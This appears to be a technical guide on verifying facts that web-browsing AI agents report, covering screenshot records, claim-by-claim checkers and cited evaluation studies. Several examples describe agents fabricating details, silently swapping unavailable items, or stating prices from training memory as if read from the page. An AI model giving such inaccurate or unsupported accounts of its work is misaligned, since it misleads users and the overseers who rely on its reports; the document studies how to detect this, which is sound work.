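When an agent ticks a filter, the results may not change. Some sites do nothing until the visitor presses "Apply", and others take a second or two to reload. A screenshot taken too early shows a ticked box above the old results, and the accessibility tree may also list the box as ticked. The agent can check whether the filter worked by looking for signs in the results, such as a change in their number or a matching detail in each entry.

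A filter that works can still mislead. In a house-cleaning task that Rosset and colleagues include, the agent selected weekly cleaning on one platform but recommended a provider from a different source. Nothing in the run confirmed that this provider offered weekly cleaning. A checker searching for the word "weekly" would have found it, but not in connection with this provider. Even if the provider had come from the filtered list, the filter would have been indirect evidence, because a platform may match loosely or rely on outdated profiles.

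An agent can misread a sorted list when it sees only part of it. A screenshot shows only the entries in the window, and page text may include only those the site has loaded. These entries are enough to find the cheapest item if the list is sorted with the lowest price first. But if sponsored items come first, or the agent reads the list before the new order takes effect, the cheapest item may be further down.

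In Rosset and colleagues' example of such an error, an agent had to find the cheapest certified pre-owned Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It filtered for certified cars from 2019 or later within 200 miles, sorted them by price from low to high, and chose one, even though a cheaper listing was still visible in the filtered results. A human annotator had been inclined to trust the run because the search was set up correctly.

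It is unclear why the agent passed over the cheaper car. Comparing the chosen car's price with its own listing would probably not have exposed the mistake, because an agent can choose the wrong car and still copy its price correctly. Checking that a car is the cheapest requires comparing its price with those of all the other cars in the list.

No single count covers all of these errors, so it is hard to say how common they are in full runs. Using their checker, the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues found an average of 0.21 to 0.49 "selection" failures per run for GPT-5 and 0.44 to 0.79 for Fara-7B, depending on the set of tasks. This class includes wrong products and unmet conditions, but also silent swaps of an unavailable item for a similar one. Other misreadings may fall under "output contradiction", a type of hallucination, or under "computational mistakes", whose definition includes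 misreading.

### Unfamiliar layouts

An agent that reads one design well may struggle after the site is redesigned. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests agents on an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six designs from different eras of the web. The content and the 231 goals are the same in every version, so differences in success come from the design.

Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, had success rates of 20.4% to 27.8% across the six versions with HTML, 19.4% to 27.5% with the accessibility tree, and 2.6% to 21.4% with screenshots in which the page's elements were labeled. With plain screenshots, it almost never succeeded. Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents relying on images are more vulnerable to redesigns, but the evidence comes mainly from the Qwen models. For Gemma-3 12B, the gap between the best and worst versions was about 7 percentage points with either HTML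 or labeled screenshots.

Training on one design can make an agent worse at others. After the text model Qwen-3 4B was trained on only the oldest design, its success rate on a modern design fell from 18.8% to 9.7%. Its success rate on the oldest design was 23.0% after that training.

*TIMEWARP* measures whether agents complete tasks, not whether they read the wrong value. An agent may fail because it can't find the search box, which some older designs put at the bottom of the page, or because a pop-up ad gets in the way. To measure misreading, a researcher would need to record the value the agent reports on each design. If the agent gave the adult price on five designs and the senior price on the sixth, the sixth design's layout would be the likely cause.

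### Telling misreading from memory

When an agent reports a wrong value, comparing it with the rest of the page and with the model's closed-book answer helps to find the cause.

1. Find the correct value and check whether the model received it before answering. If it didn't, the agent may have filled the gap from memory or settled for another value on the page.
2. Search for the wrong value in everything the model received up to the step at which it first stated that value. Include other ways of writing it, such as 1,200 and 1.2k.
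3. Compare the wrong value with the closed-book answer.
4. Use the table to choose the most likely explanation.

| | Matches the closed-book answer | Doesn't match the closed-book answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stands elsewhere on the page | The record can't decide between misreading and memory | Suspect misreading |
| Appears nowhere on the page | Suspect memory | Suspect a guess or a transcription error |

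The results are grounds for suspicion, not proof, partly because numbers can match by chance. If a page contains 40 different whole-dollar prices spread evenly between $1 and $100, a wrong price the agent remembered from training has about a 40% chance of matching one of them. The location of the match therefore matters. A wrong adult price that matches the senior price on the next line is much better evidence of misreading than one that matches the price of a mug in the gift shop.

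If the value matches neither the page nor the closed-book answer, comparing it character by character with the correct value can help separate a slip from a guess. A single missing letter, as in "Caron", points to a slip. The agent may also have calculated the value, such as a family's total ticket price, in which case each price in the sum needs checking separately.

A transcription error can also look like a misread row. In the *TableVista* example, the final answer of 16.3 appeared elsewhere in the table, and only the model's written reasoning showed that it had misread 11.8 before reaching that answer. The Porsche error is easier to classify. If the agent gave the price of another car in the list, and the listing was too recent for the model to know from training, the agent made a selection error. The cleaning case has no wrong number to look for, so a checker has to search for the whole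 claim that this provider offers weekly cleaning.

Crossed-out prices are a common reason an agent's answer matches both the page and the model's training data. If a ticket used to cost $40 and now costs $30, the page may show both prices, and the training data may include the $40 price. An agent that reports $40 could have read the crossed-out price or ignored the page. Changing the crossed-out price to $43 on a copy of the page and running the extraction again would help distinguish the two. If the agent then reports $43, it must have read that price from the page.

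## Recording what the agent saw at each step

These comparisons depend on knowing what the model received and when. The browser's history lists the addresses the agent visited, but not how far it scrolled, what had loaded, or how much of each page the harness passed to the model. If the harness doesn't save this information during the run, it can't be reliably recovered later.

### A sample record

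The harness assembles the model's input at every step, so the safest record is a copy of that input. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, present a system that helps people check a web agent's answer. It converts logs from different harnesses into a common form, with an observation, the model's reasoning, an action and an address for each step. Checking individual facts takes a few more fields. This is what a harness might store when an agent notes the museum's adult ticket price:

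| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Run and step | Run 212, step 7 |
| Time of the screenshot | October 7, 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Address | `/visit/tickets?lang=en` on the museum's site |
| Browser state | Scrolled down 640 pixels; logged out; location set to Chicago |
| Image sent to the model | `step07-sent.png`, 1440×810, fingerprint `9f3c` |
| Original image, not sent | `step07-full.png`, 1920×1080, fingerprint `b21e` |
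| Text sent to the model | `step07-tree.txt`, the first 200 of 340 lines of the accessibility tree |
| Earlier images still in the input | Steps 5 and 6 |
| Notes before | "Opening hours: 10–5" |
| Action | Add a note, then click "Exhibitions" |
| Notes after | "Opening hours: 10–5. Adult ticket: $30" |
| Claim | "An adult ticket costs $30" |
| Location of the evidence | The "Adults" line in `step07-sent.png` |

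The task, the model's exact version and the harness settings stay the same throughout a run, so the harness can store them once. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. If someone replaces or edits the file, the code no longer matches. (The ones in the table are shortened.)

The last field ties the claim to one place in one saved file. *Actions with Receipts* (2026), a paper on auditing agents, explains why a looser link isn't enough. A citation can point to the right passage without showing that the agent had reached it before making the claim, and a log that records the order of events may not identify the passage. A checker can also find support in a passage other than the one recorded during the run.

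A model may fill in that location after the run. *LEDGER* (2026) separates capturing records from arranging them around claims, which is sensible because the arranging can go wrong. HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to pick out the snippets of evidence behind an answer, and human annotators judged 446 of 532 snippets valid. Some of the others weren't on the page at all because the model had treated reasoning as page content, an error nobody could have found from the snippets alone.

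### Choosing what to capture

A screenshot of the whole page may contain text that the agent never saw. Suppose a ticket page lists a $25 price far below the part the agent viewed, and the agent reports $25 from its training data. A checker with the whole-page screenshot would wrongly conclude that the agent could have read the price there. Saving only the visible area causes the opposite error if the agent also received the page's HTML, because a price it read only in the HTML will seem to have no source.

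Material that was not sent to the model is still worth keeping if the record marks it as such. *VeriCUA* (2026), which presents a checker for agents that operate computers, includes a run whose final screen shows cheap shoes. The accessibility tree shows that the agent was on a keyword search page instead of the required category page, and that some prices were above the limit. A checker with only the last screenshot could easily have passed that run.

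It is better to record both the full-resolution image and the reduced one the model received. With only the full-resolution image, a checker may fault the agent for ignoring a price that was illegible in the version it received. With only the reduced image, the checker may misread the price and reject a correct claim. In Han's case, the service shrank the images after the harness sent them, so the harness never had the version the model received. A harness can avoid this by shrinking each image to the service's limit before sending it.

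The record needs to include the screenshot the model received, even if it shows a half-loaded page. Some recorders take a separate screenshot a moment later, when a price missing from the model's screenshot may have loaded. If the agent filled in that price from its training data, it will then seem to have read it on the page. If the recorder takes its screenshot too early, a price the agent did read will seem unsupported.

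Rosset and colleagues represent a run as alternating screenshots and actions, so a run with 12 actions has 13 screenshots. If the harness files each screenshot under the wrong step, the checker will compare the $30 note with the exhibitions page and find no price there. *SmartSnap* (2025) points out that some checks need the images from before and after an action. The stored evidence in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) comes with a tool for measuring how similar two images are, which could help show whether ticking a filter changed the results.

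A checker that sees only the final screenshot can reject a success. *SmartSnap* gives the example of an agent that fills in a table correctly and then returns to the home page, so the final screenshot shows nothing useful. In another *VeriCUA* case, two of three automatic judges made the opposite error. They passed an answer that read well, although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer park than the one the agent chose. A record of only the last few screens would have left out the map.

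The harness should save an image at every step and let the checker select the relevant ones. For a long table, it should save one image per scroll position, preferably with some overlap, because a row of prices is hard to interpret once its headers have scrolled away. For values that appear on hover, it should take the image while the pointer is in place. If a dropdown list never appears in screenshots, the harness should save its options as text.

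### Agents that read a processed page

Some agents choose their actions from a summary of the page rather than the page itself. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) describes one such agent. Its software divides the page into sections, and a model writes a one-sentence summary of each. The agent's model uses these summaries to pick the sections that seem relevant, extracts details from their full contents, and condenses the details into about one paragraph. The agent uses that paragraph as its observation when choosing its next action.

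An error can enter at any of these stages. If the summary of a section mentions opening hours but not tickets, the agent may never open that section. The extraction step might copy "Adults $30, Seniors $22" correctly, and the final paragraph might then shorten this to "tickets from $22". If the agent then reports $22 as the adult price, it has misinterpreted a vague sentence, but a checker with only the screenshot would think it had misread the table. A summarizing model can also insert a price from its training data, which the agent would then copy from its observation.

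To locate such an error, the record needs the original section, its summary, the extracted details and the final paragraph. It also needs the time the model wrote each one, because WebChallenger reuses summaries and extractions from earlier visits, and some summaries date from an exploration of the site before the task began. The software writes a new summary when a section's elements have changed. The paper uses "elements" to mean interactive items such as buttons, so a change to a price in plain text might not trigger an update. The main model receives images on the page as descriptions written by a smaller vision model, so the record needs both the images and the descriptions.

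Summarizing pages this way helps the agent finish tasks, but it makes the agent's facts harder to trace. On 165 test tasks, WebChallenger's success rate fell from 58.8% to 41.2% when Hwang and colleagues gave the model the whole accessibility tree in a single prompt instead.

*WEB$HELL* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) converts pages without a model. It uses fixed rules to turn the HTML content into small units, each with an address, a value and the context needed to interpret it. The context for a price might include the product name and the selected option. Fixed rules can lose information, but they can't add a price from training data, and anyone with the saved HTML and the same software can repeat the conversion.

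When an action changes a page, WEB$HELL also stores the new version under a new address, logs the action, and makes the old version read-only. If the agent notes a price and then switches to weekend tickets, a checker can return to the version the agent had when it wrote the note. The software keeps these versions for use during the task, so the harness would have to export them before the run ends.

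However, the agent may not have read every page in this cache. After a search, the software downloads and stores the top results before the agent opens any of them. The agent may also use a text search that returns only the matching lines of a page. When Kim and colleagues increased the number of stored pages per search from five to ten, the agent read about as much as before, so a larger share of the cache went unread. A checker that searches the whole cache could find $25 on an unread page and treat that page as the source of a price the agent remembered from training. The record therefore has to include what each of the agent's requests returned.

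### Fetching the page again

A checker can revisit the addresses after the run instead of storing evidence. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of 110 tasks, in which agents gather information from the live web and turn it into documents, spreadsheets or slides. Because a model might complete such a task from memory, the benchmark includes "web visit checks". The checker downloads the HTML of each page the agent visited and tests whether the information in the finished document could have come from those pages, either by exact matching or by asking a model, depending on the task.

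This check catches an agent that never visited a page with the information, and it needs no stored images. But it is a weak test, because it shows only that the information could have come from a page the agent visited. The agent may have met a CAPTCHA at an address that opens normally for the checker, or it may have stopped scrolling before it reached the price. Either way, a price from its training data would pass. The check can also reject a price the agent did read, if the museum has since changed it or if a script adds the prices after the HTML has loaded.

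To limit the effect of changing pages, Gill and colleagues favored information that stays the same over time and appears on several websites. They also plan to check their reference data periodically by hand. Stable facts make the second visit more reliable, but they are also what a model is most likely to remember from training.

They decided against a frozen copy of the web because it would limit the sources an agent could find. That objection doesn't apply to saving what an agent saw while it browsed freely. They also rejected the Internet Archive, a public collection of old web pages, because it limits how often agents can request pages and its copies of niche sites are often broken. A checker can't count on finding an old version there either.

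An address may also fail to reproduce what the agent saw. If the agent sorted a list and filtered it by location, the same address may open the list without those settings. HANSEL deals with this by opening the live page and repeating the agent's clicks, scrolls and filter choices, though it can't restore content that has since changed, such as prices. In a study with 14 participants, all of whom could also see the agent's action log, people who reached the correct answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds with source links. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% with source links, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

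The agent and the checker may see different versions of a personalized page even when the site hasn't changed. A shop may show different prices by country, account or device, and a page behind a login may show the checker only a login form. A correct claim then looks unsupported, so the sample record includes the location and login status.

A second visit is most useful alongside the stored record, because a disagreement between them narrows down what happened.

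| Does the stored observation show the claim? | Does the page show it now? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The page supported the claim and still does |
| Yes | No | The page has changed, or the checker gets a different version |
| No | Yes | The agent never saw that part, or the page has changed; suspect memory or a guess |
| No | No | The claim has no support from this page |

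Sometimes the record needed for a check is missing. Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, doesn't return a list of the pages it visited, so 114 of its web visit checks counted as failures. Ten other checks passed without a real test, which can happen when a source is unreachable, among other reasons. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) proposes deciding what evidence each claim needs and keeping a fixed list of what the record should contain, so that gaps are visible. If that evidence is missing, the checker gives no verdict.

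### Storage and privacy

Rosset and colleagues report that a typical run in their logs has 47 screenshots. If each screenshot takes up one megabyte, a thousand such runs need 47 gigabytes, not counting the reduced copies.

It is safer to keep every image until the checks are finished, or to delete only the originals and keep the smaller versions the model received. To show that $25 appeared nowhere in a run, a checker needs every observation, including the irrelevant ones. In the 96 runs that Zhang and colleagues labeled for HANSEL, agents took an average of 12.26 steps, and only about a quarter of the steps contained evidence for the answer. But their definition of evidence leaves out failed attempts and blocked pages, so deleting the images from the other steps would remove some of the best signs that an agent filled a gap from memory.

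Screenshots also capture whatever else is on the screen, such as a customer's name, an account balance or someone else's message. The accessibility tree may contain the same details, and the action log may contain a password the agent typed. Login cookies, which keep a browser signed in, don't belong in the record because anyone who obtains them may be able to get into the account. Gill and colleagues recommend running their benchmark with a new Google account, and they got permission from the people whose personal information appears in their tasks. An agent browsing freely will come across personal information from people who haven't been asked for permission.

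Blacking out private details helps, but the record should mark the hidden areas. Otherwise a checker may assume a hidden price was never on the page and reject a correct claim.

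## Checking extracted claims against the screenshots

With a complete record of a run, a checker can compare each fact the agent reported with what was on its screen. Most published checkers give one verdict on the whole run, usually whether the agent completed its task. The procedure below applies their methods to single extraction steps. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published method, which splits an agent's final answer into claims and looks for each one in the run's screenshots.

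Judging an agent's claims can give very different results from judging its runs. Nam and colleagues tested an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash on 220 tasks on live English and Korean websites. According to their checker, the agent gave a useful-looking answer in 83.2% of tasks. The share fell to 48.6% when the agent also had to have seen the evidence the task required and kept its main claims within that evidence. In one example, an agent was asked what the health site WebMD says about burnout. It answered that WebMD recognizes burnout as a real medical condition, but it had only reached a page of search results with headings such as "Diabetes Burnout", and none of its screenshots showed that statement.

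### The procedure for one extraction step

1. Split the agent's output into claims, each small enough to be true or false on its own.
2. For each claim, select the screenshots that could bear on it. Leave out any from after the step at which the agent first stated the claim.
3. Transcribe what the screenshots show before looking at the claim.
4. Compare the claim with the transcription and choose a verdict.
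5. Record the screenshot, and the region of it, that the verdict relies on.

Suppose an agent writes, "Adult tickets are $30 at the weekend, and the museum closes at 5." This contains a price claim and a closing-time claim. Splitting the price claim further, into "there are adult tickets" and "something costs $30", would make it useless, because both parts would pass on a page where $30 is the weekday price. A claim has to keep its subject, its value and any conditions. If the agent answers only "$30", the checker has to take the rest of the claim from the task.

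Some claims don't appear on any page because the agent worked them out. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,464 criteria for judging agents' investment-banking work by the main kind of check each required. They found that 21.2% mainly required recalculating a figure from its inputs, and 16.2% mainly required matching a stated value to its source. Web tasks probably need less recalculation, but checking a family's total ticket price would still require it.

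A claim can also depend on an earlier mistake. Rosset and colleagues describe an agent that had to find who had the longest last name among the members of two boy bands and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is a longer name. Their checker, the Universal Verifier, deducted points for the choice but not for the net worth, because the agent did look up the person it had chosen. Separate verdicts show where the error began, but the user still gets the wrong person's net worth, so the record should note that the second claim depends on the first.

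The checker can start with the screenshots that were in the model's input at the extraction step. If the claim isn't in them, the checker has to search everything the model received earlier, including page text and accessibility trees. The agent can't have used a later screenshot, even if it shows the right value. If the final answer repeats a note, the extraction step is the one where the agent wrote the note.

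The model transcribes the screenshots before it is given the claim, because the claim may bias the transcription. If it is checking for $25, it may read a blurred $26 as $25. In their transcription prompt, Nam and colleagues instruct the model to copy the text with its original numbers, to mark unreadable parts, and not to judge the run or compare anything with the answer. The model also describes non-text content, such as badges, selected options and the contents of photos.

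With these transcriptions, their checker agreed with human judgments 89–97% of the time, depending on run length, compared with 58–72% when it worked from the images. Hiding the answer can't explain the whole gain, because the image versions also gave the model many screenshots at once, in one case at reduced size.

Transcription can omit or alter what a screenshot shows. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the transcription left out the relevant details, so the later steps couldn't verify it. A checker can avoid this by returning to the image before it rejects a claim. The prompt also lets the model correct slightly garbled text to a common product term, as long as it notes the doubt. That is reasonable for product names but dangerous for prices, because the transcribing model could replace an unclear digit with one from its own training data.

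With a second prompt, the model links each claim to numbered entries in the transcription and quotes the matching text. Every claim must appear in the output, even if nothing supports it, so the model can't leave out the difficult ones. With a third prompt, the model decides whether the linked entries support the claim. The rule is that "plausible inference is not evidence", and a claim fails if the explanation for accepting it needs a word such as "likely" or "suggests".

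For example, a user with a finance background wanted a beginner-friendly data analytics certificate from the course site Coursera. The agent waited on the home page for two steps, then recommended a Google certificate and described its curriculum. The home page had a card with the certificate's name, so the claim that it exists passed. The claims about its curriculum and its suitability for beginners failed. The linking step had also accepted the title as proof of what the program's description said. The researchers corrected this error in the published example.

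This design is better at finding unsupported claims than at explaining them. The linking step looks for entries that support a claim, and the final judge receives only those entries. If the agent reports $25 and the page lists $30, the judge may find no support for the claim but never receive the $30 entry. To diagnose errors, a checker should link every entry about the same item, including those that contradict the claim.

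If the checker does not find the claim anywhere, there is no screenshot region to cite, so the record needs to list every observation the checker searched.

### Filtering by key points

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, a checker built for the paper's own benchmark. It addresses the problem of how many screenshots from a run to give the model. Some earlier checkers used only the last screenshot and missed what came before it, while others used all of them and overloaded the model.

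WebJudge first lists the key points of the task, such as the location and rating a restaurant must have. A model then describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Screenshots that reach a set score go to the final judgment, along with the task, the key points and the agent's actions.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because some agents don't return one, and because Xue and colleagues found that invented statements in an answer could mislead the checker. This is sensible for judging whether an agent applied the right filters, but it leaves reported facts unchecked. If the museum's page lists $30 and the agent reports $25, WebJudge can still pass the run because the agent reached the right page.

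Its filter is still useful for checking claims if it scores each screenshot's relevance to the claim instead of the task. An agent asked for ticket prices may add that parking is free. A filter based on the task might discard the only screenshot that mentions parking, which would make the claim seem invented.

### Listing every claim

The *WebGym* checker from Bai and colleagues uses a looser filter. It prompts a model to answer yes or no to whether each screenshot contains anything relevant to the task, and to answer yes when in doubt. This is safer for checking claims, because keeping an irrelevant screenshot only adds some processing, while dropping a relevant one can lead the checker to mark a supported claim as unsupported.

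The checker then looks for the facts the task requires, ignoring the agent's answer, and separately checks the answer's claims for hallucinations. One unsupported claim fails the whole answer. The prompt includes a warning that agents often make things up. It also covers answers that report no result, so an agent shouldn't pass by saying it couldn't find a price that was on its screen.

A misread price could pass both checks. If the agent gives the museum's senior price as the adult price, the first check passes because the adult price is on the screenshot, and the second passes if the checker looks only for the number rather than the full claim.

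*WebGym* is for training, where failing the whole answer makes sense because rewarding a partly invented answer would encourage more invention. But a user who has collected 40 prices would rather know which one the screenshots don't support. The prompt already requires a finding on each claim before the verdict, so the harness only needs to save those findings.

Bai and colleagues also give an example of why splitting matters. The task was to find which food groups the Whole30 diet program eliminates and why. The agent listed the groups and gave general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. When the checker evaluated the answer as a whole, it counted the reasons as confirmed by the screenshots and passed the run. When it evaluated the list and the reasons separately against the same screenshots, it found the list but no explanation for each group, and it failed the run, as a human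 had. In the first check, the well-supported list probably made the reasons look better supported than they were.

### The Universal Verifier, step by step

Researchers at Microsoft and the browser-hosting company Browserbase designed the Universal Verifier to find small errors in long runs. Its main unit is the criterion, a requirement it derives from the task and assigns a number of points.

1. A model reads the task, but not the run, and writes the criteria.
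2. The model scores the criteria using only the text of the agent's actions.
3. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
4. For each criterion, the system selects the few highest-scoring screenshots, up to a limit called k.
5. A model examines each selected screenshot and writes down the evidence it contains for the criterion.
6. A model compares the assumptions behind the criteria with this evidence. For example, a product may turn out not to exist.
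7. A model scores the criteria again with the screenshot evidence, which takes precedence over anything the agent said.
8. Further steps look for actions the user didn't ask for, decide whether the run succeeded, and classify any failures.

Writing the criteria first prevents the model from fitting them to the agent's behavior. In early versions, one call both wrote and scored the criteria, and the model tended to choose requirements the agent had already met. Claims come from the agent's output, so nobody can write them in advance, but a researcher can decide before the run which facts the agent should return and what would count as evidence for each.

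The criteria must also include only what the task requires. For a task to find a concert on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify, an earlier version of the checker added requirements for ticket information, an event link and Spotify links. The agent scored 5 of 9 points and failed. Without the added requirements, it scored 5 of 6 and passed. A claim checker can make a similar mistake by attributing a claim to the agent that it never made, such as that a $30 price includes tax.

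Step 3 produces a relevance matrix, with a row for each screenshot and a column for each criterion. These are four rows from the run in which the agent had to buy a recommended face wash on Amazon:

| Screenshot | Identify the face wash | Find it on Amazon | Move toward the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 13 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

For the first criterion, the system would select screenshots 9 and 8 before screenshot 3. Once a screenshot scores above 7, the system can ignore earlier ones that scored below 5. Because the system selects screenshots separately for each criterion, a long shopping sequence can't displace the one screenshot that shows the name of the face wash.

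When two screenshots have equal scores, the later one is chosen because it probably shows the latest state of the page. This works for checking what is in a shopping cart at the end of a run, but it can select the wrong screenshot for a fact the agent noted earlier. If the agent notes a $30 weekday price and then switches the page to weekend tickets, the later screenshot may show $34. Excluding screenshots taken after the extraction step solves this, and the latest remaining one is often the one the agent was reading.

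Criteria also don't cover claims the task didn't ask for, which the *WebGym* hallucination prompt is better suited to catch. The agent's unrequested remark about free parking falls under no criterion, so the Universal Verifier doesn't select screenshots to check it. A claim checker would give the remark its own column in the matrix.

### Why scoring twice exposes invented claims

The Universal Verifier scores a criterion twice, first from the agent's own account and then with the screenshots included. If the agent wrote that it had opened a paper and found a gain of 6.2%, the criterion may get full points the first time because the account is coherent. If the screenshots show 2.8%, the second score is lower because they contradict the claim that the first score relied on.

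Screenshots can also lead a scorer to accept an answer that the agent had no basis for. Suppose the actions show an agent opening the museum's home page and answering "$30", with no sign that it looked for a price. A scorer with only the text has no reason to accept the answer. But if a banner on the home page happens to show "Adults $30", a scorer with the screenshots may accept it without asking whether the agent used the banner. Rosset and colleagues worried about scorers filling in a basis for a claim that the agent made without one. So a score that rises when screenshots are added is also a reason to look more closely.

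Some differences between the two passes are harmless. Many agents write little about what they read, so claims that the screenshots fully support will seem to have no basis in the agents' text. Neither pass would flag a price the agent remembered from training if the agent said it had read the price and the page happened to show the same one.

### What a check costs

Rosset and colleagues report that checking a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. Writing the criteria, checking them for dependencies and scoring them from text took three calls. Scoring relevance took 47, one per screenshot, because a single call can compare a screenshot with all the criteria. Examining the selected screenshots took 10, one for each different screenshot. The limit of five screenshots per criterion would have allowed up to 15. The comparison with reality, the second scoring,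 the search for unwanted actions and the final verdict took four more.

That makes 64 calls. The listed steps include an optional call for criteria that apply only under certain conditions, which would account for the 65th. Running the last three steps three times and taking a majority vote would add six more.

Almost three quarters of the calls score relevance, so the number of calls depends mainly on the length of the run. These calls can run in parallel, and a smaller model can handle them. Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, WebJudge-7B, to do the equivalent work for WebJudge. WebJudge-7B still has to process every screenshot, but WebJudge then needs only two calls to a larger model, however long the run is.

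A claim checker can save calls by transcribing each screenshot once and reusing the text. A run with 47 screenshots and 12 noted facts would then take 60 calls: one to split the notes, 47 to transcribe the screenshots and 12 to judge the facts. If the checker starts with the screenshots from the extraction steps, and all 12 facts are on eight of them, it needs only 21 calls. But one unsupported claim near the end of the run can wipe out most of this saving, because the checker then has to search all the earlier screenshots.

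### Letting the checker choose what to open

The Universal Verifier follows the same steps for every run. Dücker and colleagues instead built Gandalf, a checker that is itself an agent. For each criterion, it decides which files to open, which tools to use and in what order, and it stops when it reaches a verdict. It works on a copy of the files of the agent it is checking, so it can't change the originals.

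Gandalf can judge many criteria in one session and reuse what it has already opened. In the main tests, it covered each task's criteria, typically about 100, in two sessions. With Gemini 3 Flash, it roughly matched the accuracy of the best alternative at a fifth of the cost. Those tests used spreadsheets, presentations and other office files, where one criterion may require opening a formula and the next may require comparing two documents. In a web run, the extraction step already identifies where the checker should start, so there is probably less to gain from letting the checker choose where to look.

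*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a more constrained version. Its checker starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the actions. If it needs more evidence, it opens earlier screenshots and then, if necessary, interacts with the environment itself. For extracted facts, it would be better to start from the extraction step. Interacting with the environment would also show what the checker could find after the run, which may differ from what the agent saw.

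A checker can stop as soon as it finds a line in a screenshot that clearly supports the claim. To conclude that a claim appears nowhere, it has to go through every observation up to the step where the agent makes the claim, and a checker that chooses its own evidence may stop after three or four. A reasonable compromise is to let the checker choose where to look for support but require it to search all of them before it rejects a claim.

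In *VeriCUA*, a probe agent collects screenshots for the criteria. If it finds none, the judge receives the latest screenshots from the original run. These may help show whether a task ended well. But if an agent noted a price at step 7 of 30, the last few screenshots come from much later in the run and may not show it, so a checker that relied on them could easily call a correct price invented.

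### Five kinds of evidence

A verdict of "supported" or "unsupported" hides differences that matter for fixing an agent. The Universal Verifier compares claims with screenshots using five categories:

| Category | Example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction: the screenshots show the opposite of the claim | A booking calendar is on the page, but the agent says there is no booking system | Fail |
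| Fabrication: the claim has no basis in the evidence | The agent gives a price that appears in no screenshot | Fail |
| Omission: the agent didn't view everything it needed | The agent names the best hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its two divisions | Fail |
| Supported inference from absence: nothing on any page suggests the thing exists, and it isn't commonly known to exist | No page has any booking controls, and the agent says online booking isn't available | Pass |
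| Visual confirmation: the screenshots confirm something the agent left unsaid | The agent had to find female cardiologists and didn't mention their gender, but the page has their photos | Pass |

The cardiologist example is weak because a photo only shows what a doctor looks like, and a checker has to infer the rest. A highlighted size on a product page would be a safer example of a claim that a screenshot can confirm. Agents can also invent details about photos. In an example from Nam and colleagues, an agent viewed pictures of a recreation area and said that they showed a child playing in the sand, but human annotators found no support for this detail.

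Checking the wording of a claim against the screenshots can reveal a contradiction or a fabrication, but a checker can detect an omission only if it knows what the agent should have looked at. Nam and colleagues had people write down the evidence an answer would need for each of their tasks. For a simple ticket price, the list might contain only the price, the type of visitor and the date it applies to. The list for a question about a protection plan might require the plan's name, price, accident coverage and warranty terms, without specifying which page the agent should use. When two annotators independently wrote lists for 50 tasks, a third judged the lists equivalent for 48.

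### "Not shown" and "shown to be absent"

The hardest distinction is between an omission and a supported inference from absence, since something is missing from the screenshots in both cases. Rosset and colleagues separate the two by whether the missing thing is commonly known to exist. The agent should have looked for the second hockey division because people commonly know it exists. But if the screenshots show no online booking for a particular business, the agent may conclude that the business doesn't offer it, since online booking there isn't commonly known to exist.

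This rule makes the verdict depend on what the checker knows from training. Suppose an agent looks at a museum's ticket page, sees no student price, and reports that there are no student tickets. A checker that associates museums with student discounts may call this an omission, while another may consider student tickets optional and pass the claim. Under the stricter rule from Nam and colleagues, the claim would presumably fail with either checker unless the page explicitly stated that there were none. They acknowledge that their rule may give too little credit to answers that combine evidence with common sense.

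A checker can test the claim "the museum has no student tickets" better by looking at how much of the relevant material the agent saw than by estimating how likely the museum is to offer them. The table applies this test to the claim.

| What the agent saw | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We do not offer student tickets" | Supported | The page says so directly |
| The whole price list, with its beginning and end in view and no student price | Supported, unless the page points to more prices elsewhere | A complete list can show that something is missing |
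| The adult and senior prices at the bottom edge of the window | Not shown | The student price could be on the next line |
| A site search for "student" with no results | Not shown | The search may not cover ticket prices |
| Only the home page | Not shown | The agent never reached the prices |

The second verdict still involves an inference, since a museum could offer a discount that its price list doesn't mention. The fourth could become stronger if the same search box found other tickets the museum sells. If a search for "senior" also returned nothing, that would suggest the search box doesn't cover prices.

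The agent can avoid part of the problem by claiming only what it found. The screenshots can usually confirm "I found no student price on the ticket page", whereas "There are no student tickets" is a broader claim about the museum. A checker shouldn't treat the first as the second, including when it rewrites an answer as a list of claims.

### One wrong number under different checks

The agent that gave the wrong figure for CIDEr, a caption-quality score, had to report the main applications and notable performance comparisons of an image-captioning model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. It reached the abstract of the paper about the model, but gave the improvement in CIDEr as 6.2% instead of 2.8%. Rosset and colleagues describe this as a subtle but critical error that even people are likely to miss.

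| Check | What it has to work with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The agent's actions and answer | Passes, unless the agent had written down 2.8% earlier |
| Last screenshot only | The answer and the final screen | Catches the error only if the abstract is still on the screen |
| WebJudge | The task, actions and selected screenshots, but not the answer | Passes, because it has no 6.2% to compare with the abstract |
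| *WebGym* hallucination prompt | The answer and selected screenshots | Fails the answer, if the abstract was selected and the checker reads it correctly |
| Claim by claim | The full claim and a transcription of the abstract | Fails the claim and points to the line with 2.8% |

The text-only check can confirm only that the agent opened the right paper and returned the kind of figure the task asked for. A last-screenshot check may add no useful evidence if the agent went back to Hugging Face before answering. It might then fail the answer for lack of evidence, but it would also fail the correct answer, 2.8%, for the same reason.

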